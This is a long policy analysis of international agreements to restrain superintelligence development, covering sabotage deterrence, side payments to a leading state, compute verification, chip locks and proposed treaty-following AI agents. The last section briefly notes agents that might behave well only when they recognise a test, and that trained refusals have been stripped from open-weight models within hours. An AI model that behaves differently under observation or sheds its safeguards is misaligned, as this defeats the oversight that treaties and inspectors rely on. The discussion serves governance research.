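Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a more drastic kind of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming power through it. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

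The threats form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert interference and could go on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

MAIM is meant to prevent a bid for dominance from succeeding, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens terrible punishment afterwards. In the formula, MAIM lowers the chance of winning. A rival could also steal the leading model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely do this under current security. Theft would take away much of the prize for a breach, though it would not stop one.

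Threats to disable AI projects can deter states only if they can see what their rivals are building, have some way to damage it, and make clear what would provoke them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that current AI projects largely meet these conditions. Frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and most labs have poor security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines, accept inspections and avoid hardening their projects against attack. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

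### Seeing a breach in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can watch each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are easier to count than new ideas, he points out, but new ideas can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also worries about false alarms. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

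A red line around automated research would also be hard to enforce because AI takes over research gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to superintelligence development, compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. The rival would have to decide at each step whether that step was worth risking a war over. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use threats of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threats.

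Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be exact. The United States has never said which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If it proved faster, states could choose an earlier red line.

The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, but a company could move from AI-assisted to automated research without outsiders noticing. MIRI's solution seems better for an agreement because it would move the red line back to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of compute. However, states would have to stop much earlier and give up some of the benefits of AI.

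### Whether the threat is credible

Even a state that saw a breach in time might not be able to stop it. Developers save copies of a model during training and could restore one after an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but did not halt it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

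The target can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy, which suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the risk that American AI will dominate them to the risk of nuclear war. This objection is especially serious when the target is the dominant developer. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but there the stronger state was attacking the weaker one, and China would have to attack a state stronger than itself.

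Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need to meet the standards of nuclear deterrence by which critics judge it, because it does not depend on striking back or even on anyone knowing who was responsible for the sabotage. They think sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. They present MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years until states can agree on something more stable.

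The greatest danger is that threats could start the war they were meant to prevent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a moment that neither could recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had named the dynamic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that both deterrence and an unrestrained race make escalation more likely. This is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to racing, but a weaker reason to prefer it to an agreement that made both sides slow down.

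Mazarr expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, so that no single breakthrough would let one country disarm the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that American data centres be hardened and dispersed to protect them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. If AI does advance gradually, these measures might well make war less likely. But they would also make a leader harder to bind, because its rivals would lose their means of stopping it from breaking an agreement.

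### Could sabotage hold up an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as the "scaffolding" for agreements, arguing that a wary state will not promise to halt its AI programme unless it can detect and stop cheating by others. *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues that international restraint would probably need credible deterrence. It acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but predicts that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would be worried enough to enforce the rules. This is plausible for two worried governments, but it does not help if the dominant developer is not worried.

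Deterrence without an agreement has a basic flaw. The RAND critics argued that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The formula also implies that if complying is worth no more than failing, any chance of winning justifies an attempt. Deterrence therefore requires making compliance more attractive than a failed attempt, which an agreement can do by offering benefits to states that comply and imposing sanctions on those that do not.

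Sabotage and sanctions can reinforce each other, so that neither needs to be as strong as it would on its own. Suppose the stronger party would have a 60% chance of winning if nobody interfered. To bring this below its limit of 7%, sabotage would have to stop about nine attempts in ten. If a failed attempt also led to the sanctions that raise the limit to 22%, sabotage would have to stop only about six in ten.

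An agreement could also make the threat less dangerous. It could replace a vague red line with a limit on compute, and inspections would reduce false alarms. It might even settle whether carrying out the threat would be legal. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. The judges in *Nicaragua v. United States* held that a state may use force in self-defence only after an armed attack, and a training run is hardly an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change until governments treat a bid for dominance through AI as an act of war, but a treaty that specified in advance what its members could do to a forbidden data centre would be a firmer legal basis.

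The leading state would have to agree to stay vulnerable to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they gave up most missile defences in 1972. A treaty could forbid members to bury, fortify or scatter their largest data centres. But the two sides in 1972 were equals, neither could disarm the other, and the defences they gave up did not yet work very well. Under an AI treaty, the United States would be leaving its most valuable industry open to attack by a weaker rival, and a president with the means to protect it would have trouble justifying that decision.

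Even if the leader accepted this arrangement, it would not last forever. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better chips and algorithms will make deterrence temporary. As developers learn to do more with less hardware, a forbidden project will need fewer buildings and less electricity, so rivals will find it harder to detect and stop.

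## Inducements that could make the leader prefer an agreement

If the leader does better inside an agreement than outside it, nobody has to threaten it into joining. Governments have often paid other states to join treaties, but mostly they paid weaker states to accept rules the leading states already wanted. Most proposals for AI do the same, offering poorer countries chips, models or money in return for staying out of the race. A dominant developer already has all of these, so it would need a different offer.

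### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreed to stop altogether.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 the rich members also paid into a fund to cover the poorer ones' costs, starting with $160 million for three years and promising another $80 million if China and India joined. India had planned to expand its CFC production, but it joined in 1992. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed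 to Fail*, it did so because its potential export market was shrinking and the fund would help pay for the phase-out.

The United States needed no such persuasion. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe had not. By 1986 American producers expected more limits at home whatever other countries did, and a treaty would at least restrict their European competitors too. DuPont, the world's largest producer, could also hope to sell substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and were unlikely to sell while CFCs were legal. An American industry group endorsed international limits in September 1986, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

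The country as a whole stood to gain even more. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country followed. Montreal is therefore good evidence that payments and trade limits can bring followers into a treaty, but it provides little evidence about how to win over a reluctant leader.

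The Montreal Protocol may be a better precedent for companies. AI developers that expected strict national rules might prefer a treaty that also restricted their foreign rivals. But CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and its substitutes did the same job. An AI company that gave up superintelligence would have no comparable product to sell.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and all others. The others accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes access to nuclear power as their compensation. The five promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline, and more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons.

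The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states down to nine, although American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan may have contributed more than help with reactors did. The treaty's inducements have also weakened somewhat. In 2008 the main suppliers, at American urging, agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested several bombs.

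*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This could work on a country that has to buy its chips from American companies, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which would be one of the sellers.

### When carrots and sticks change the result

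In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett works out when treaties like these can hold without anyone to enforce them. He starts from the point that a threat to punish a country for leaving is credible only if the other countries would still want to punish it after it left.

Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If three countries cut, each gets 12 in benefits for a cost of 10, a gain of 2. Each stays in because if one quit, the other two would each get only 8 for their 10 and would stop cutting too, leaving the quitter with nothing.

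With four countries, each gains 6 if all of them cut. If one quits, the other three still gain 2 each, so they continue, and the quitter gets benefits of 12 without cutting. The total gain from cooperation has risen from 6 to 24, but the agreement now collapses. Barrett finds more generally that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation in this way only when the total gains are small.

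A trade ban can keep all four countries in the agreement. If the members stop trading with any country that stays out, and this costs the outsider 10, quitting brings only 2 and all four stay. Payments help when one country's costs are higher. Suppose that cutting would cost the fourth country 20. It would lose 4 by joining and gain 12 by staying out without a trade ban, so the others would have to pay it 16 for cuts that are worth only 12 to them. With the ban, staying out brings it only 2, so a payment of 6 is enough, and the others still come out ahead. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and fund worked together on India in roughly this way.

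A dominant AI developer is like the country with high costs, except that the others have no strong trade ban to reduce the payment it can demand for joining. The others may also weaken the agreement to persuade it to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, comply and make substantial cuts at the same time. The 1992 climate convention had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it required no cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require some, and the United States refused to ratify it. Canada and Japan then demanded easier terms before ratifying, partly because they feared that polluting industries would move to countries without limits, as AI companies could.

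Barrett's result is more encouraging for an agreement between two leading states. If one of them starts racing, the other will usually want to race too, so its threat to end the deal is believable. But his model assumes that all countries are equals and that none can win outright by leaving.

### Paying the leader

In the earlier repeated game, a party got 3 in each period it complied, 5 in the period when it cheated, and its outside option from then on. A leader with an outside option of 3.2 refused the deal. If the others pay it 1 per period and stop as soon as it cheats, complying is worth 4, and the lowest discount factor at which it complies is

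(5 − 4)/(5 − 3.2) ≈ 0.56.

A much smaller payment would get the leader to sign, since anything above 0.2 makes the deal worth more than 3.2. But with a payment of 0.3, the leader complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.94. Negotiators who offer the smallest payment the leader will accept may therefore end up with a member that cheats.

The payments also have to stop quickly if the leader cheats. If the others took a whole period to notice, the leader would collect 6 in that period instead of 5, and the required discount factor would rise to about 0.71.

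Payments made in advance do not bind the recipient. To a party with a discount factor of 0.9, a single payment of 10 is worth as much as 1 per period forever. But once paid, the party keeps the money whether or not it complies, so it again compares 3 inside the agreement with 3.2 outside and leaves. Canada, for example, supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

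A deposit that the leader loses if it cheats would work better. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 essay on how the United States might trade the benefits of AI for international agreements, suggests putting valuable resources into escrow. The escrow holder would have to be out of the leader's reach, which is hard to arrange when the leader is a superpower.

### What others can offer

Other states have more to offer a leader than money, and some of these offers are easier to withdraw than others.

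| Offer to the leader | Who can make it | What they can do if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on their own AI | Mainly China | Resume racing, as they would want to anyway |
| Markets, chips and equipment | Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Cut it off, at a high cost to themselves |
| A promise not to sabotage its data centres | China and Russia | Threaten sabotage again |
| A weighted vote in a joint project | All members | Leave the project, though the leader may keep the technology |
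| Limits that preserve its lead | Mainly China | Stop observing the limits |

China's restraint is probably the best of these inducements. China gives something up by holding back, so its threat to end that restraint is credible, whereas European governments might hesitate to close their markets because they would lose access to American models.

This restraint would also insure the leader against losing the race. Suppose the outside option of 3.2 is the expected value of a gamble, with a 75% chance of winning a race worth 5 per period and a 25% chance of losing it and getting −2.2. A cautious government might already prefer a certain 3 from the agreement. If it put its chance of losing at 30%, the gamble would be worth only 2.84, and even a government indifferent to risk would take the deal. However, the more confident the leader is of winning, the less this insurance is worth to it.

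The value of a promise not to attack likewise depends on how likely an attack is without it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or expect to win the race themselves. If they are right, safety from attack could be worth a lot to Washington. But American officials who doubt that China would attack will not concede much in return for its promise.

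Limits that preserve the leader's position, as the 5:5:3 ratio did for battleships, require the leader to give up less, but followers are less likely to accept them for long. The United States could offer China some of the benefits of its AI in return, although it would then be providing an inducement instead of receiving one.

### Chips for Peace and benefit sharing

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the best-known offer of this sort. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and keep countries outside the agreement from building dangerous systems. Any member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and the data centres that run them. The United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so losing access would be a serious threat to most countries.

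O'Keefe hopes that a formal organisation would also restrain its more powerful members from acting alone. But the plan depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith, and he acknowledges that they may regulate national champions leniently for security reasons. He also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient break the agreement and keep the chips and models it received, much as India kept its reactor.

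*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Access over the internet is the easiest to withdraw, because the provider can cut it off at any time. This makes it a safe inducement for the leader to offer, but Dennis and colleagues point out that it also gives the leader a way to coerce the recipients.

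American policy has tended to use access to computing power to keep the country's lead. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to replace the rule with something simpler, and the administration dropped it before it took effect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to help Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in compute. These policies may win partners for the United States, but they do not give it a reason to slow down.

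### A joint project on the Intelsat model

The United States once shared control of an important technology that it could have developed alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in satellite technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

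President Kennedy's government had committed to an international system before it consulted them. It wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that effort. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network that served only rich countries.

Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For important decisions it also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win some European support. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, and provided for the American company that managed the system to hand over that role.

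This is a rare case of an undefeated leader keeping a promise that reduced its control. But the United States had expected its lead to shrink, and by 1973 it had got the type of satellite it wanted. Its armed forces had their own satellites, so its security did not depend on the joint ones. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control.

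Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project, and members would stop training frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release an AI model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so all nine together would just reach two-thirds of the votes.

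The United States would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips, along with a near-monopoly on the most advanced AI. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and thinks these benefits would make it politically possible. The plan probably offers the leader enough to be tempting, but it does so by making the American position even stronger, and it binds the United States mainly to its allies.

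China could buy a share of the project but would not be a founder. Countries that stayed out and stopped training frontier models would share 10% of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1%. Because China is only about seven months behind, it is unlikely to give up its own programme for a share that small.

### If the leader is too expensive to buy

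An inducement has to make complying worth at least as much to the leader as racing. In the earlier model of a breach that could end the contest, the stronger party got 3 from complying, 2.5 if it raced and failed, and 10 if it raced and won. With a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth 6.25, so the others would have to offer it at least 3.25 per period, which is more than the 3 it gets from complying. If winning were worth 100, they would have to offer more than 48.

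Scher contrasts the market for CFCs, worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is rough, since one figure is the size of a market and the other is the value of a single company, but buying out the AI industry would cost far more. The payers would also face a free-rider problem, because each country would prefer the others to pay.

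Forethought argues the opposite, that large gains could make agreement easier because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. This is convincing for countries that would otherwise get very little. It could also apply to a leader that mainly wants wealth, because a country that AI had made fifty times richer might not care much about becoming a hundred times richer. It does not apply to a leader that wants military superiority, which it would lose by sharing. The leader would also have to expect large gains under the agreement, so the argument suits a joint project better than a halt.

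A leader that seriously fears losing control of its own AI would accept an agreement in return for much smaller side payments, because dominance would be worth less to it. Side payments are therefore most useful with a government that is already worried, but not quite enough to accept limits without compensation.

### If the leader later stops sharing

The leader may also make promises of its own, such as sharing AI profits with countries that give up their programmes. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI could let the leading country break nearly all its commitments with few consequences for itself. It could have new weapons, enormous wealth and perhaps even protection from nuclear attack, so it would no longer need anything the others could withhold. The essay calls this commitment problem formidable and leaves it unresolved.

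Shares in an American AI company would not guarantee foreign governments a lasting claim on its profits. They could collect dividends for years, but they would depend on American courts to protect their property, and on the American government to obey those courts when the stakes were highest.

The essay therefore distinguishes between sharing benefits and sharing power. A country such as China might give up its own programme only if it got real control over the most advanced systems. Other countries would also have to get this control before the leader became too strong to need their consent. If the technology allows, Forethought's 2026 plan would encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. This would give America's allies more than a promise, as long as the United States had not secretly kept a complete copy.

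## Verification, notice periods and technical locks

A promise not to keep a secret copy of a model is worth little if nobody can check it. The other states also have to discover a breach early enough to respond.

### The timing test

An agreement can stop a breach only if the other parties can detect it, decide on a response and act within the cheater's breakout time.

Finke cites two building times for data centres large enough to train frontier AI. The fastest so far took about 4 months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site, which would use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, should take 12. Suppose a state needs a new data centre to break out and gains a decisive advantage as soon as the site is finished. Suppose also that other states need two months to notice the construction, one to agree on a response and two to carry it out. They could stop the 12-month project in time,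 but the 4-month project would be finished a month before their five-month response was complete.

A leader that already owns the chips may need far less time than either, because it can reassign them to training in a building that already has power and cooling. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A million of them could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, and would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 40 minutes. The others could therefore no longer count on seeing a construction site first. The leader would still have to turn the new model into an advantage that the others could not undo, and nobody knows how long that would take.

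Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds the timing test into a model of two countries that pause AI development, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It would take longer than six months because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, a secret programme begun one year into the pause would take only 8.6 months, and one begun after two years would take 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach would therefore catch one in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

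Gan also calculates how much inspection an agreement needs. In the paper's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. But a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Inspectors would have to find breaches about eight times as fast to reduce that to below 5%, and at Gan's assumed prices the extra inspection would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

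As breakout times shrink, even the minimum inspection gets more expensive. In the example, it stops being worth the money after about 19 months, or 32 months if inspection costs half as much. These figures are illustrative and come partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In one of its runs, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader is still first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

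The model is least informative about a breach by the leader. Gan calculates the follower's breakout time but assumes 12 months for the leader's, and notes that the agreement would fail sooner if the leader's time also shrank. Breakout times shrink because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited the production of new chips would last longer.

### Ways to check a limit on training

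Inspectors would probably start by finding the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. Visits could begin as soon as governments allowed them, but location reports would need more secure chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

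Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A site with 5,000 chips might look harmless but still contribute to a forbidden run.

Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre's owner declares what the chips were used for, inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work, and the owner then shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. This last step gets harder as the limit gets stricter. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million are enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 0.5% of the compute needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but five times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

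*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that states could combine, so that one might catch what another misses.

| Method | How it would work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Work on chips whose owner has broken their security, or on older chips without the features |
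| Taps on the network | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Encrypted data, and traffic between chips that the taps cannot reach |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' power use with the declared work and re-run parts of it | Violations small enough to fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | A project run by a few loyal, closely watched people |
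| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | Employees who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A well-guarded project, or one whose evidence other states do not believe |

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest part of the system, and perfect records from every known data centre are no help if it has a hidden one. Baker and colleagues' methods also cover only large amounts of computing, roughly what thousands of chips can do in several months, so they could miss a run only slightly above a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

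Verification methods that rely on people could start soonest. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model (OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors), and any of them might reveal a violation. But Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Most technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of research and development, but they think physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology if governments allow it.

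### What inspectors might learn

Governments have a good reason to refuse such access. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not enough to endanger the inspected state. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information confirming compliance can also reveal other weapons or targets. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, a state may prefer an arms race.

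Verification can expose the leader's secrets, and AI makes this problem worse. A rival that learned how a warhead works from an inspection would still need the materials and factories to build one, but if it copied a model's parameters, it would have the model. It could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage. The follower runs similar risks but has less worth stealing.

Katzke and Futerman discuss work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that inspections reveal more when the technology is closely integrated with a state's other activities. A missile silo has one purpose, but an AI data centre might serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. Katzke and Futerman still think that states could control superintelligence without solving this problem perfectly.

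Nuclear inspectors have checked some things without seeing everything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how, under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Nearly all states have also told the International Atomic Energy Agency where their nuclear energy facilities are.

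Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers that run the tests, while the inspected state would guard the building and control what left it. The inspectors might leave with only a "pass" or "fail" for each test. Such a facility could protect a model's parameters fairly well, but states would have to build it first, and it would not hide the location of the data centres being tested.

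### Leaving lawfully

Inspections do not stop a state from openly leaving a treaty. Many arms treaties have an "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause like the one the United States used to leave the ABM Treaty. The member decides for itself whether events qualify, so the clause mainly guarantees the other members some warning. The notice period was three months for New START, six months for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

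Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement. This is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, so most of them require longer notice. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so Finke argues that members should be able to free themselves from the limit in the same time and stay ahead.

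This reasoning is about protecting members from an outsider, but they may also need protection from a leader that leaves. In the earlier example, notice would save them the two months they needed to detect a breach, but they would still need three months to decide and act. Four months' notice would then be just enough, but it would be far too short if they had to spend a year building data centres before they could compete. The leader could also spend the notice period preparing a large training run to start on the day its obligations ended. A longer notice period for the member with the most computing power would reduce this advantage, although that member would probably object.

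Finke's full recommendation is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

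Finke acknowledges that with a fixed end date, developers who expect the agreement to lapse will use the last months to prepare for a race. Five years is also much longer than the 19 months in Gan's example. The two are not directly comparable, because Gan models a complete pause and Finke a cap on training compute, but chips would pile up under both.

Finke wrote the recommendation for a world without technical locks, where the great powers would keep their promises mainly to protect their reputations. A leader that wanted to leave early would have to wait four months or accept some embarrassment.

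### Data centres that need several keys

Finke considers it more promising for members to hold keys to each other's AI data centres, so that any member could stop the others' AI development by withholding its key.

An agreement could require chips that run at full speed only with a valid licence, signed digitally by several states and lasting, say, a month. If one state refused to sign the next licence, the chips would slow down when the current one expired. States could then enforce the agreement without bombing a data centre or waiting for inspectors to prove a violation to the whole world.

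The members would have to decide how many signatures a licence needs. If every state had to sign, any one of them could shut down the leader's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this by requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. But then a leader with enough loyal allies could block a shutdown.

The state where the chips are located could expel the inspectors in a day and have its best engineers undo the lock. The record of chip security is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop, and 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in the technologies Intel and AMD use to protect data on chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory.

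Nobody has tested such a lock on a large number of AI chips against a determined government, so estimates of how long it would hold are guesses. A government might need only days if it already knew of a flaw it could exploit through software, but probably months if its engineers had to open and alter hundreds of thousands of servers. The United States would have an advantage in breaking the locks because American companies design most of the chips. It might know the chips' weaknesses before anyone else, and it could order new chips without locks, though these would take months to arrive.

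Most chips in use today would also need to be replaced or fitted with extra devices. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper option, which is to place a secure processor beside an existing chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. A government that tried to break these locks would risk losing the chips it needed.

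They also suggest limiting the connections between chips. Chips could have fast links within groups of 128 but only slow links outside their group. The slow links would be enough for answering users' questions but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. Technicians could undo this by installing new cables, perhaps within weeks at a large site, so the limit would work best with cameras that inspectors could trust.

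A lock can be useful even if it can be broken. Suppose the leader needs four months to break out and the others need five to stop it, including two to detect the breach. If breaking the lock takes two months and sets off an alarm at once, the leader needs six months and the others need only three. But if the leader knows how to break the lock undetected, it may still win by a month or more, and the others may have relaxed because they trusted the lock.

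### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government that wants to break a treaty needs people to do the work, and some of them may refuse or talk to the press. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that AI agents loyal only to their government would be less likely to do either. It proposes building agents that generally obey their government but refuse orders that would breach a particular treaty.

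Before acting, such an agent would check whether its goal or plan might conflict with the treaty. If so, it would work out what the relevant clause means, perhaps using rulings from a court set up by the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to be a breach, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed. An agent asked to help prepare a forbidden training run, for example, would decline and might suggest a smaller one. The proposal is meant to reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make some promises, such as sharing the benefits of AI, nearly irrevocable.

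*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for this. An agent might favour interpretations that suit its government, or behave well only when it recognises a test. These problems may become easier to solve as AI improves, but the government would still control the agents.

That government could undo the arrangement almost at once by giving the job to a different model, or to agents in a department the treaty did not cover. It could also add hidden instructions or retrain the agents. Researchers have removed trained refusals from open-weight models within hours, so a government with full access to its own models could probably do the same in days. If it withdrew from the treaty lawfully, the agents might no longer have any obligations to follow.

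The other members would therefore have to keep checking which agents the government was using. This would require much of the inspection that the agents were supposed to replace. Shared keys could help if the chips ran only models that several states had approved. Replacing the agents would then take as long as breaking the lock on the chips, but a government could still use any unlocked chips it had hidden.

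## How a state's promise reaches its AI companies

Companies cannot sign treaties, so a government that agrees to limit AI must then impose that limit on the companies that train the models, and this process can fail at several points.

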